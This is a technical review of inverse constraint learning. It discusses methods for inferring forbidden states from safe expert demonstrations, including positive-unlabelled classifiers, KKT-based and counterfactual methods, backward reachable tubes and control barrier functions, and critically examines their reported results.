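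Errors also compound along a trajectory. Anwar and colleagues score a trajectory by multiplying the feasibilities of its steps, and Papadopoulos and Vouros raise two objections that seem to conflict. The first is that one doubtful step can give a whole trajectory a low score, which makes the agent too conservative. The second is that the agent may still choose a trajectory with a high reward even though its steps score only about 0.5.

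A path can look almost certainly forbidden and still be more likely than a safe one. If each of its ten steps has a value of 0.5, then $\zeta(\tau)$ is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. But the maximum entropy model weights a trajectory by $e^{R(\tau)}\zeta(\tau)$, so each of those steps cancels only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, units of reward. If this path earns 10 units more than a path known to be safe, it is $e^{10}/1024$, or about 22, times as likely.

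The score of 0.001 is also a poor summary of the evidence, because multiplying the ten probabilities treats the steps as independent. If all ten steps cross one field of unknown status, either all of them are forbidden or none are, so the chance that the path is allowed is still one half. The score also depends on the sampling rate. At twice the rate, the same path has twenty steps and a score of one in a million. A 1,000-step demonstration in HalfCheetah would score 0.00004 even if the classifier gave each step 0.99.

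### Safe states that only the learner visits

States that only the learner visits get a direct signal, but that signal is wrong whenever the state is safe and the expert happened not to go there. For example, an expert who always walks on the left side of the upper bridge leaves no data on the right side. If the learner walks on the right, the classifier starts to label that side as forbidden.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* reports that states without data end up inside the learned constraint. In its simplest test, a robot crosses a square with a round obstacle in the middle. The learned constraint covers the obstacle and also the open area far from it, because the expert's trajectories were concentrated around the obstacle. A safety filter trained on the learned labels had no collisions and reached the goal in 80.6%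 of trials, modestly below the 86.2% for a filter trained on the true labels. ROCBF, a rival method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, also had no collisions but reached the goal in only 9.8% of trials.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* is a way to train a classifier when only one class has labels. The demonstrations are the positive examples, and the learner's states are an unlabelled mixture of allowed and forbidden ones. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, first train an ordinary classifier to tell demonstrated states from the learner's, and then reinterpret its output. They assume that, throughout the allowed region, the expert and the learner spend their time in the same proportions. Every allowed state in the training data then has the same probability $f$ of coming from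 a demonstration, and

$$P(\text{demonstrated}\mid s) = f \cdot P(\text{allowed}\mid s)$$

If $f$ is 0.4, a state that is certainly allowed gets an output of 0.4, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would wrongly forbid it. The correct threshold is $0.5f$, or 0.2.

Peng and Billard tuned the threshold by hand and used 0.2 or 0.3. At 0.2, an ideal classifier forbids a state only if the learner visits it more than four times as often as the expert. This protects safe states that the expert rarely visits. A safe state that the expert never visits still gets an output near 0, so any such threshold forbids it unless the network fails to distinguish it from nearby demonstrated states.

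Peng and Billard's rerun of Anwar and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment shows how much the threshold matters. The plain classifier, which had done badly in the original experiment, recovered the constraint about as accurately as the ICRL method. It had done badly because it outputs 0.5 for states that both the expert and the learner visit. Even a learner that copied the expert perfectly would keep accumulating cost, so the multiplier $\lambda$ kept rising and the policy lost reward. When they counted only outputs below 0.2 as forbidden, $\lambda$ settled and the reward eventually caught up. The original result is therefore weak evidence that the plain classifier learns a worse constraint.

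States can also change groups during training. Once the learner has learned to avoid an area, its new trajectories contain no samples from there, so the area counts as unvisited in the next update. Peng and Billard call the result "constraint forgetting". In one run around an irregular obstacle, Anwar and colleagues' method had identified most of the obstacle by iteration 18. By iteration 26, the learner's paths nearly coincided with the demonstrations and the network had stopped identifying part of the obstacle. By iteration 30, the learner was violating the true constraint.

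To remedy this, Peng and Billard's algorithm stores the states it is most confident are forbidden in each round and keeps training on them. With this memory, the method recovered the constraint more accurately and violated it less often than Anwar and colleagues' method on the irregular obstacle and on a task with two walls. The two methods performed similarly when Ant had to avoid a single wall. Peng and Billard's method still got some of the obstacle's outline wrong, which they attribute to the limited coverage of six demonstrations.

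### Using distance as evidence

The assumption that expert and learner behave alike in the allowed region is a strong one. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, replace it with a rule about the coverage gap. Their method, PUCL, works in two steps:

1. It takes learner trajectories that earn more than the demonstrations, apart from an allowance for an imperfect expert, and measures the distance from each state to the nearest demonstrated state or states. If the distance exceeds a threshold $d_r$, it labels the state "reliably infeasible".
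2. It trains an ordinary classifier on the demonstrations and the reliably infeasible states, including those from earlier rounds.

PUCL mostly leaves learner states unlabeled if they are less than $d_r$ from the demonstrations. But once per round, it takes the state on each trajectory closest to the infeasible set and adds it to that set, in case the expert passed close to the true boundary.

With a threshold of zero, nearly everything outside the demonstrations counts as forbidden, so the size of the forbidden region depends heavily on $d_r$. Peng and Billard describe $d_r$ as the user's belief about that size. They set it to 0.12 for a robot arm moving in two dimensions and 0.03 for one moving in three. For HalfCheetah, whose state mixes positions, angles and speeds, they rescaled every variable. They then chose the threshold so that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained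 policy would count as forbidden, a figure that cannot be derived from the demonstrations.

In one test, the learner had to infer a hidden speed limit. The arm could move at up to 0.58 m/s in each direction, but the imagined user wanted no more than 0.48 m/s along one axis and 0.19 m/s along another. Peng and Billard measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions divided by their combined area. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. From 30 demonstrations, PUCL reached an IoU of 0.87, against 0.77 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Policies trained under PUCL's constraint broke the limit in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for those trained with the other method.

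The results for avoiding tall cylinders in three dimensions reveal what a low violation rate can hide. Peng and Billard paired PUCL with two ways of producing a policy:

| | Reinforcement learning | Modulated controller |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the true forbidden region found | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Share of the learned region truly forbidden | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| IoU | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Unsafe steps | 0.47% | 0.15% |

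Both policies were almost perfectly safe, yet more than half of the space that PUCL ruled out was free of obstacles, and the learned region was roughly twice the size of the real one. This is expected of a distance rule, because a shortcut through an obstacle also passes through open space on either side of it, and that space may be far from the expert's detour.

PUCL improves the labels of learner-only states. At unvisited states its classifier extrapolates like any other.

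### Measurements away from the data

Zhang and colleagues tested how different training signals affect a network's predictions for states outside its training data. For each of five simulated robot tasks, they held 200,000 recorded transitions from imperfect policies out of constraint learning, then checked which ones each learned constraint allowed. The simplest version trained on demonstrations alone and required only that their costs be at or just below zero. Another version added the conditions that an optimal trajectory must satisfy under a constraint. A third used only counterfactual trajectories, which served as examples of forbidden behaviour. The full method combined all of these signals.

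| Task and hidden limit | Truly allowed | Demonstrations only | With optimality conditions | Counterfactuals only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 77% | 43% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speed | 63% | 48% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 47% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 43% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, speed | 26% | 46% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

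Trained only on demonstrations, the network classified a little under half of the transitions as allowed in every task, whether the true share was 26% or 77%. The probability that it gave a forbidden state a higher cost than an allowed one was between 0.45 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is the clearest direct evidence that fitting the demonstrations alone teaches a network almost nothing about states outside them.

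The optimality conditions made the constraint too permissive in four of the five tasks, and the ranking stayed poor there. But in HalfCheetah the same probability rose to 0.98, so expert data can sometimes be informative well beyond the demonstrations.

Using counterfactuals alone gave the best average ranking, 0.78, but the learned cost still rejected every transition. A learned cost can therefore rank unseen states roughly correctly even when its threshold for rejecting them is badly wrong. In HalfCheetah, the resulting policy hardly moved, so it had no violations but a return of −3, compared with 2,338 for the full method. The overly strict constraint did not always prevent violations. In the Ant task with limited joint speeds, the policy broke the limit in 163 of 1,000 steps, compared with 15 for the full method. The policy learns only from transitions that the constraint allows, so it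 probably had too little to learn from when the constraint rejected nearly all of them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared learned and true constraints over the whole floor of four small mazes, including places that no trajectory reached. Their method had an average IoU of 0.71. ICSDICE, the main earlier offline method, reached 0.43, although it had 7,000 additional transitions that could include violations. To put the methods on a common scale, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest cost as forbidden, regardless of the threshold each method would otherwise have used. The test therefore measures whether a method puts the forbidden region in the right place, but it can't detect that a method forbids twice as much as it should.

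## Inferring forbidden states from rewards the expert gave up

An expert who passes up a better path must have a reason. If the learner can exclude every reason except a prohibition, the better path becomes evidence about states that no demonstration visits. The argument has three premises:

1. The expert is optimal, so no permitted trajectory earns more reward than the demonstration.
2. The learner knows the reward.
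3. The expert could physically have taken the better path, from the same start to the same goal.

If a path with higher reward than the expert's were permitted, the expert would not have been optimal, so any such path must break the constraint somewhere. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood gives a softer version of this argument, in which a higher-reward path is only more likely to be forbidden.

In the lion cartoon, the route over the lower bridge earns 10 and the expert's route earns 9, so something on the lower route is forbidden. It could be the bridge or the path leading up to it, since either would explain the detour equally well. The argument still gives no information about the upstream bridge. This inference doesn't depend on the coverage gap. A path that earns more than the expert's is evidence even if it runs a kilometre from the nearest demonstration, but the argument says nothing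 about a state right beside a demonstration if no such path passes through it.

### When a premise fails

Suppose the best permitted path is 100 metres long and the expert walks 105. A permitted alternative of 102 metres is shorter than the demonstration, so the learner wrongly concludes that something on it is forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, allow for this by assuming a limit on how suboptimal the expert is. If demonstrations are never more than 10% longer than the best permitted path, only alternatives shorter than 105/1.1, or about 95 metres, must break the constraint. A looser limit lowers this threshold, so the learner can classify fewer alternatives as forbidden.

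In a test where people steered a simulated car around a box, Chou and colleagues instead assigned each alternative a probability of being forbidden. The probability was 1 if the alternative took less than 90% of the driver's effort, and fell linearly to zero at 100%. The resulting map had the largest error of any in the paper.

People also settle for paths that are only locally best. A driver may pass a lake on the left, by the best route on that side, without noticing that the right side is shorter. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, therefore assume only that no small permitted change would improve the demonstration. The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* put this into equations. Suppose a robot's reward $r(x)$ rises as it moves right, the constraint permits states with $c(x) \le 0$, and the expert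 stops at $x=3$. The conditions are

$$c(3)\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,c(3)=0,\qquad r'(3)=\lambda\,c'(3)$$

where $\lambda$ is again the price of the constraint. Because $r'(3)$ is positive, $\lambda$ and $c'(3)$ must be positive too, and then $c(3)$ must be zero. The boundary is therefore at 3, with the forbidden side to the right. The learner gets this without having to find a better path, but the conditions describe only the immediate surroundings of the demonstration. They leave $c(10)$ completely open.

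A wrong reward is harder to detect. If the expert took a longer route for the view and the learner counts only travel time, the learner will wrongly infer that the shortcut is forbidden. The 2020 method can leave parts of the reward unknown, in which case it classifies a state as forbidden only if the state is forbidden under every combination of reward and constraint that fits the demonstrations.

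Zhang and colleagues tested their method with a neural network's estimate in place of the true reward. When the network learned only to predict the size of the reward, the final HalfCheetah policy broke the limit in 134 of 1,000 steps, compared with 54 under the true reward. Training the network to also match the reward's slopes, meaning how it changes with each state and action variable, reduced this to 51. But in the Ant task with limited joint speeds, even the better estimate led to 67 violations, compared with 15 under the true reward. This training also requires the slopes of the true reward, which a learner who doesn't know the reward wouldn't have.

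A wrong model of the dynamics has a similar effect. If the learner overestimates how sharply a lorry can turn, it will find shortcuts that the expert could not have driven and forbid harmless states along them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for constraints with a known form and a few unknown parameters, a small error in the learned dynamics shifts the estimated parameters at most roughly in proportion, provided the solution is well behaved. They also tried to recover a position limit of −3, using a single demonstration to learn both the dynamics and the limit. The estimate was −2.98 for HalfCheetah but −2.05 for Ant, whose demonstration satisfied the optimality conditions less well.

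### Searching for better trajectories

Chou and colleagues' 2018 method searches for better trajectories directly. It assumes that the learner knows the dynamics, the limits on the controls and the effort the expert is minimising, such as path length. A whole trajectory can be treated as a point in a space with one coordinate for each state variable and control at each step. The trajectories that take less effort than the demonstration and obey all the known limits form a region in that space.

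The algorithm draws points from the region by *hit-and-run sampling*. It starts at a point inside, picks a random direction, jumps a random distance along it without leaving the region, and repeats. In the long run the samples cover the region evenly. If the dynamics are linear and the effort is quadratic, the region is an ellipsoid, and the algorithm can calculate where each line leaves it. For other systems it must locate the boundary by trial and error, which makes sampling slower.

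The method then divides the state space into cells and tries to label each one safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstration must be safe, and every better trajectory must pass through at least one unsafe cell.

A long path that skips the expert's detour gives the learner very little information. If it crosses ten cells of unknown status, it rules out only one of the 1,024 ways to label them, the one in which all ten are safe. If it crosses a single unknown cell, that cell must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of the demonstration fixed and vary only a few points at a time. This works when effort adds up along the path, so that reducing the effort of one segment always reduces the total.

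A 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle illustrates the gain. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets.

| Demonstrations | Sets consistent with the demonstrations | Sets also consistent with all better paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, which leaves $2^8 = 256$ possible sets of unsafe cells. The better paths that the expert did not take prove that six of the eight are unsafe. At least one of the last two must also be unsafe, but no task has a shorter path that crosses only one of them. Further demonstrations of this kind therefore could not show which.

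### What a better trajectory can prove

To test whether a cell is provably unsafe, the algorithm labels it safe and uses a solver to search for a labelling of the other cells that fits the data. If none exists, the cell is unsafe. The algorithm can prove a cell safe only if a demonstration passes through it, because labelling one more unvisited cell unsafe never conflicts with the data.

Proving that an unseen state is safe requires an assumption about the shape of the constraint. Chou and colleagues' 2020 method assumes that the unsafe region is a union of simple shapes, such as boxes, and can add boxes until some arrangement explains the demonstrations. The method guarantees that a state is safe if no arrangement that fits the demonstrations could cover it, and unsafe if every such arrangement covers it. Otherwise it returns "unsure". A guarantee of safety in a large unvisited region therefore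 depends on the assumed shape as well as on the demonstrations, and it can be wrong if the true unsafe region needs more boxes than the method has added.

The 2018 paper by Chou and colleagues proves that, without such assumptions, only states within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe set can ever be proved unsafe, where $\Delta x$ is the farthest the system can move in one step. To prove that one state on a better trajectory is unsafe, the learner must know that all the others are safe, including the ones just before and just after it. Those two are at most $\Delta x$ away, so the unsafe state must be within $\Delta x$ of the edge. If the unsafe set is a round pond with a radius of 10 metres and the system moves at most half a metre per step, only the outer half-metre ring can be proved unsafe, which is less than 10% of the pond. The ring gets thinner as the steps get shorter, and in continuous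 time only the boundary can be proved unsafe.

In practice, the set of states that can be proved forbidden is often smaller still. If the expert minimises path length, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it provides no evidence about the states beside it. States along the middle of a long straight wall can't be proved forbidden either, because no shorter path cuts through just one of them. A vehicle that can't turn sharply also has fewer alternative paths to compare with the demonstration.

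Dividing a continuous trajectory into grid cells appears to get around the limit because the method can then prove interior cells unsafe, but some of these proofs are false. If the sampled points along a trajectory skip the cell where it crossed the obstacle, the algorithm has to mark another cell on the same path as unsafe. In a test with a simulated car, it marked a cluster of free cells to one side of the obstacle as unsafe because the sampled trajectories had cut through the obstacle on their way there. Chou and colleagues can guarantee only that such errors stay within the distance the vehicle could cover during the sampled segment, although further demonstrations through the free cells would correct them.

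To fill in the interior, the method adds a preference for maps in which neighbouring cells have the same label. With this preference, it reproduced a U-shaped obstacle exactly for a simple point robot. The labels of the interior cells then depend on the preference, and the guarantee no longer applies.

A proof that states are forbidden covers many more unseen states if the constraint depends on a known feature. In another test, a robot had to avoid slopes steeper than 0.05. The method divided slope values, rather than positions, into cells and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. The limit applies everywhere on the map, however far from the demonstration, but only because slope was already known to be the relevant feature.

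### Better behaviour in recorded data

Sampling whole trajectories requires a good simulator. In *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) instead look for better behaviour in existing recordings. Their method, ICSDICE, estimates *superior distributions*, which are patterns of visits to states and actions that would earn more reward than the expert. It does this by solving an optimisation problem that assigns weights to recorded behaviour, without running a policy in the environment. It infers the constraint from the states and actions that the superior distributions include and the expert avoids.

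Reweighting can't create transitions that nobody recorded, so if no recording contains the lower bridge, it can't reveal a better route across it. This is why ICSDICE needs its second dataset, from policies that may break the rules. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, between 23% and 74% of that dataset broke the hidden limit. Such recordings may already exist, for instance from accidents or from before a rule took effect. Collecting them on purpose would mean deliberately breaking the rules, which learning from a safe expert is meant to avoid.

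### Counterfactual KKT

Zhang and colleagues' Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which appeared in October 2026, learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. It uses them to train a dynamics model, $\hat f$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The cost function $c$ is a second neural network, trained with two losses. A state and action are permitted if $c \le 0$.

The KKT loss applies only to demonstrated transitions:

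$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KKT}} = \Big\langle \|\nabla L\|^2 + 10\max(c,0)^2 + 0.01\,(\lambda c)^2 + 0.1\,|c| \Big\rangle_{\text{expert}}$$

Here $L = -r + \lambda c + \nu^\top(\hat f - s')$ combines the reward, the constraint and the dynamics, with $\lambda$ and $\nu$ as multipliers. Its gradient $\nabla L$ with respect to state and action should be zero when no small change can help, as in the example of the robot that stops at 3. The term with weight 10 penalises a cost above zero on the expert's behaviour, and the next term requires $\lambda$ to be zero away from the boundary. In practice, the method calculates $\lambda$ from $c$ instead of solving for it, so that $\lambda$ is small well inside the permitted region and grows towards the boundary.

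The last term, $|c|$, which has an arbitrary-looking weight of 0.1, stops the network from giving every demonstration a very negative cost. By keeping these costs near zero, it also places the demonstrations close to the threshold, which can change whether the constraint allows states far from them. In a version of the method without the gradient term, removing $|c|$ raised the share of held-out Hopper transitions that the constraint allowed from 9% to 45%, which happens to be the true share. The ranking of those transitions barely changed.

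The KKT loss is a simplification because it leaves out the links between each step of a trajectory and the next, which the full optimality conditions include. An action that looks poor on its own can be worth taking for its effect ten steps later. Zhang and colleagues tried the full conditions, but training failed numerically on two tasks and the rewards collapsed on the others. They list the missing links between steps as a limitation.

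The other loss supplies evidence about states the expert did not visit. The algorithm takes a window of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and adds random noise to each of the expert's actions. It then runs the altered actions through $\hat f$, starting from the same demonstrated state. It scores the resulting rollout by

$$\hat J = \sum_{h=0}^{23}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^{24}\,\hat V(s_{24})$$

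where $\hat V$ estimates how much reward can still be earned from the last state. Without $\hat V$, a robot that gained speed by throwing itself forwards would score well, even if it fell over at step 25. The algorithm keeps the rollout if it scores higher than the expert's original actions do in the same model. Running both through $\hat f$ prevents a model that is generally too optimistic from favouring the altered actions.

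Zhang and colleagues justify this selection with a lemma. If the expert is globally optimal, the dynamics are exact, and $V$ is the highest reward that a permitted trajectory can still earn (or $-\infty$ if there is none), then any rollout that outscores the expert's actions must break the constraint within the window.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the altered actions reach no forbidden state. If no permitted trajectory continues from the last state, the score is $-\infty$ and can't be higher than the expert's. If one does, taking the altered actions for 24 steps and then the best permitted continuation gives a trajectory that is permitted throughout and earns more than the expert's, which contradicts the assumption that the expert was optimal.

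The estimate $\hat V$ is the weakest part of the method in practice. It is fitted only to the rewards that followed demonstrated states, but the lemma requires the correct value at the end of a rollout, which may be a state the expert never visited. If $\hat V$ is too high at a safe unseen state, the algorithm keeps a harmless rollout and trains the network to forbid it.

The loss for the kept rollouts is

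$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}} = \Big\langle \max\Big(m - \frac{1}{24}\sum_{h=0}^{23} c(s_h,a_h),\; 0\Big)^2 \Big\rangle_{\text{kept}}$$

It raises the average cost along each rollout until that average reaches the margin $m$, which is 1 in the robot tasks and 2 in the mazes. The designer chooses $m$, which does not depend on how far the rollout strays from the demonstration. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

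The lemma shows only that at least one step is forbidden, but the loss spreads the blame over all 24. One of these is the first state, which the expert visited and which the KKT loss is trying to keep at or below zero. Zhang and colleagues defend the average on the ground that most of the states really are forbidden. They checked the kept rollouts against the true constraints, which the learner never sees:

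| Task and hidden limit | Rollouts with a violation | States in violation | After one step | At the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 100% | 85% | 87% | 81% |
| Ant, joint speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 92% | 75% | 8% | 72% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 95% | 87% | 0% | 83% |
| Walker, speed | 100% | 97% | 100% | 95% |

In HalfCheetah, no rollout crosses the position limit after one step, because an action changes the robot's speed first and its position only later. A method that looked only one step ahead would have found no forbidden states there.

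These percentages support the selection rule less than they seem to. The robots' actions lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so over 60% of the altered actions end up at one of the limits. Noise that large may push a joint past its speed limit whether or not the rollout earns more reward. Zhang and colleagues compare the kept rollouts with the recorded dataset, where violations were 1.3 to 3.8 times rarer. A comparison with the discarded rollouts would separate the effect of the rule from that of the noise. Another of their tests gives some indirect evidence for the rule. When they kept the top-scoring quarter of rollouts instead of those that beat the expert, the final policies had more violations in all five tasks, though the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs.

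### Results in mazes and robot tasks

CF-KKT had an average IoU of 0.707 across the four mazes, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, but the gap varied a lot. With a round obstacle, CF-KKT scored 0.815 and ICSDICE 0.428, while with a wide one they scored 0.724 and 0.600.

The scores also depend on the rule that every method forbids 15% of the floor. If the true region covered only 10% of a maze, even a perfect ranking would score no more than 0.67. The score of 0.815 for the round obstacle is possible only if the obstacle covers between about 12% and 18% of the floor, so 15% was close to its true size. Someone who didn't know that size would have no reason to choose 15%.

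Zhang and colleagues also planned routes with each learned map and had a controller follow them. With CF-KKT's maps, the robot spent between 4% and 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there, because the controller cut the corners of the planned routes.

The robot tasks have far more state variables and no simple map to compare. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy under each learned constraint and counted how many of 1,000 steps broke the true limit:

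| Task and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Ant, joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker, speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

CF-KKT had fewer violations in every task, although ICSDICE had four times as much additional data. It also earned more reward in the Hopper task and the Ant task with limited joint speeds. The HalfCheetah result is weak, since its difference of 29 is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 24. In Walker, 74 violations in 1,000 steps is still a lot for a limit that is supposed to be hard.

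The constraint came from safe data alone, but the final policies for both methods learned from recordings that may include violations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that CF-KKT can produce a good policy where no such recordings exist.

The rollouts also stay near the demonstrations. The mazes are 2 units wide, and if the expert is coasting, the noise typically moves the robot about 0.17 units off course in each direction by the end of a rollout. Staying close suits a learner whose model of the dynamics is reliable only near the expert's data, but it means the rollouts find only nearby better paths. In the lion cartoon, adding noise to 24 steps of a walk over the upper bridge would never produce a walk over the lower one. A search over whole trajectories, as in Chou and colleagues' method, would find it. Where the rollouts don't reach, CF-KKT's cost function extrapolates like any other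 neural network.

### The obstacle or the point of no return

A path that earns more reward than the expert's breaks the constraint somewhere, and exactly where matters when another agent has to use the learned constraint. Qadri and colleagues consider a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. The *backward reachable tube* also contains the states in which the car has not yet crashed but is too close to a tree and moving too fast to avoid hitting it.

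An optimal expert provably behaves the same way whether the rule is to avoid the failure set or the whole tube. A policy that never hits a tree also never enters the tube, because from there it would hit one, and a policy that never enters the tube never hits a tree, because the tube contains the trees. The two rules therefore permit the same policies and have the same optimal policy, so we can't tell from any number of demonstrations which rule the expert had in mind.

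A car that crashes usually passes through the rest of the tube first. No demonstration covers any of these states, so a method limited to what can be proved can conclude only that at least one of them is forbidden. A classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's forbids them all, so given the complete coverage described earlier, it recovers the whole tube rather than just the trees.

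The proof assumes that the recording runs long enough for any unavoidable crash to happen. If a race ends at a line just in front of a wall, an expert can cross the line at full speed, and the recording will contain states from which a crash was unavoidable. An expert who meets only mild disturbances, such as light wind, might also drive through parts of the tube unharmed, because Qadri and colleagues define it by the worst possible disturbance.

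A simulation tested whether a practical algorithm behaves like the ideal one. Two cars had to get past a round obstacle of radius 1. Both had a normal speed of 0.6, and disturbances could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5, so it could reverse at 0.9, faster than any disturbance could push it forwards. The less agile car could change its speed by only 0.7 and turned less than half as fast. It could reverse at only 0.1, so it had to start turning away from the obstacle early.

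Qadri and colleagues calculated the true tubes numerically and compared them with constraints learned from each car's demonstrations. The tube and the learned constraint both closely matched the obstacle for the agile car, and both were visibly larger for the less agile one. The test was small, with one obstacle and a threshold chosen for the learned cost. But it illustrates how the effect could go unnoticed, because researchers often test constraint learning on agile simulated systems, where the tube and the failure set are almost the same.

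The tube depends on the vehicle, so a learned constraint does too. A sports car that uses a lorry's constraint must avoid states in which the lorry would have crashed but the sports car could still brake or swerve. It stays safe because the lorry's tube contains all the trees, but it gives up reward. If the lorry's tube blocks every route or contains the sports car's starting state, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

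In the other direction, from a more agile vehicle to a less agile one, there should be no loss. Qadri and colleagues show this for a constraint learned from a car so agile that its tube equals the failure set. They argue that a constraint from a *moderately* agile car would make a less agile one too cautious, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that the less agile vehicle has the larger tube. As long as a lorry can still avoid every tree, it can stay outside its own tube, and therefore outside the smaller one it inherited, so the inherited constraint doesn't restrict it further.

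The lorry has to plan ahead, however, because a safety check that only tests whether the current state is inside the sports car's tube would trigger too late for the lorry to stop.

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the trees themselves by collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each vehicle, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. They have not tested this. Every tube contains the failure set, so in theory the intersection does too. But if the tubes are nested, the intersection is the smallest tube, and demonstrations from the less agile vehicles add nothing to those from the most agile one.

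## How large a gap between samples smoothness can bridge

A path that the expert passed up is evidence only about the states along it. Between and beyond those states, a learned function can take any value. But if the designer limits how steeply the function can change, its value at one state restricts its values nearby. Control engineers use this to prove that a function has the right sign throughout a region by checking it at finitely many samples.

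### Control barrier functions

The function they usually learn is a *control barrier function* $h(x)$, where $x$ is the state. It is positive on states that the engineer wants to certify as safe and negative outside them, much like a cost function with its sign reversed. It must also fit the dynamics. In every state of the safe set, at least one available action $u$ has to satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

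Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. For example, if $\alpha(h)=h$ and $h$ is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, the robot may approach at up to 3 m/s from 3 metres away, at up to 0.1 m/s from 10 centimetres away, and not at all once it reaches the wall. An agent that starts in the safe set and always picks an action that satisfies the condition therefore never leaves the set.

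A barrier function can depend on distance alone if the robot can stop instantly. For a lorry, it must also take speed into account, because a valid safe set has to exclude the whole backward reachable tube that Qadri and colleagues describe, which is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

Engineers often use a barrier function as a *safety filter*. Another controller proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the condition.

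### From samples to the states between them

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn $h$ for a system with known dynamics. They impose conditions at sampled states and then prove that the conditions hold at the states in between. The proof needs two definitions. A *Lipschitz constant* of $h$ is a number $L$ that limits its steepness:

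$$|h(x)-h(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\|$$

With $L=2$, moving a distance of 0.1 changes $h$ by at most 0.2. An *$\varepsilon$-net* of a region is a set of samples such that every state in the region is within $\varepsilon$ of a sample, so $\varepsilon$ is the largest coverage gap.

Suppose that every sample $x_i$ has $h(x_i)\ge\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a margin above zero. Any state $x$ in the region has a sample within $\varepsilon$, so

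$$h(x) \;\ge\; h(x_i) - L\,\|x-x_i\| \;\ge\; \gamma - L\varepsilon$$

The right side is at least zero if $\varepsilon \le \gamma/L$, so smoothness can bridge a coverage gap no larger than the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that $h$ stays negative between unsafe samples.

A margin of 0.2 and a Lipschitz constant of 2 allow a gap of 0.1 between a state and its nearest sample. If distance means the largest difference in any one state variable, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.2, so five samples per variable cover a range of 1. A unit square takes 25 samples. A unit cube in 12 dimensions takes $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, and one in 18 dimensions, the number of state variables in HalfCheetah, would take about 3.8 trillion.

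Robey and colleagues draw a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each demonstrated state and work only inside the union of these balls, the *covered region*, instead of covering a whole cube. The demonstrations then automatically form an $\varepsilon$-net of this region, and a small dataset gives a small region.

The barrier condition also needs a proof, because an action that satisfies it at a sample might fail at a nearby state. Robey and colleagues require the expert's action at each demonstrated state to satisfy the condition with a margin of at least $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$. If the margin for that action has a Lipschitz constant $L_q$ as the state varies, the same action still satisfies the condition at every state within $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}/L_q$ of the sample. Demonstrations that steer away from danger are therefore the most useful, since they raise $h$ quickly and leave a larger margin.

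The smoothness argument applies to the learned function $h$, not to the hazard. A lamppost between two demonstrated paths has no effect on the Lipschitz constant of $h$. The theorem assumes that the whole covered region is truly safe, which rules out such lampposts. Robey and colleagues say that a designer can easily ensure this by shrinking $\varepsilon$ or dropping demonstrations near the boundary, but this requires knowing roughly where the boundary is. Knowing that the expert always keeps at least $\varepsilon$ away from every hazard would also be enough. In their examples, the true constraint is known in advance, and the task is to find a set within it that the agent can stay in forever.

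### The cost of a proof

The proof needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a looser bound requires more samples. For a neural network, computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and the simplest bound, which multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, is usually far too high. If the true constant is 2 but the bound is 20, the allowed gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, and covering the unit square takes 2,500 samples instead of 25. The barrier condition also requires a bound on how fast the slope of $h$ changes. For neural networks, Robey and colleagues knew of no general method except estimating this bound from samples, which can miss the place where the slope changes fastest.

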